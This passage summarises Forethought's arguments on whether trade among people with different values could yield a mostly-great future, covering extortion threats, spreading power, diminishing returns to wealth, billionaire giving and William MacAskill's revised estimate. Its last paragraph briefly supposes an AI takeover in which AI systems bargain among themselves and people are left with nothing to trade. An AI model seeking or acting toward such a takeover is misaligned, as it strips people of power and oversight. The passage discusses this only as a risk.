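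- Nobody may carry out destructive threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them in order to extort resources from someone who does. If bad things count for more than good ones, even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value.
- Power must be spread widely enough that somebody with the right values has some of it.
- The majority must not ban what minorities value, and nobody may make irreversible decisions too early.

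Wealth might make people with slightly good motives more generous. In another invented example, a person gives a millionth of their concern to doing good, which has linear returns, and the rest to their own comfort, which has logarithmic returns. They spend the first million units of wealth on comfort and the rest on doing good, so with a billion units they give away 99.9%. A motive with very little weight can therefore receive almost all of a person's wealth if its returns diminish more slowly than those of every other motive.

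Forethought accepts this reasoning but notes that the motive whose returns diminish most slowly might not be a good one. Some people might want ever more shrines to themselves, or collect galaxies just to own them. Today's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth could earn at a 5% return, so extreme wealth has not made them especially generous so far. Still, their giving suggests that Arnault's refusal to give a stranger $77 is a poor guide to how much the very rich give overall.

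Forethought expects that trade would lead to a mostly-great future if people could prevent destructive threats, unless the right values have linear returns. William MacAskill, one of its authors, once estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to 5–10% after working through these arguments.

Forethought mainly describes a future in which people still hold power and AI systems advise them. After an AI takeover, people would have little or nothing to trade. AI systems with different goals could bargain with one another, but people would benefit from those bargains only if at least one powerful party wanted them to.
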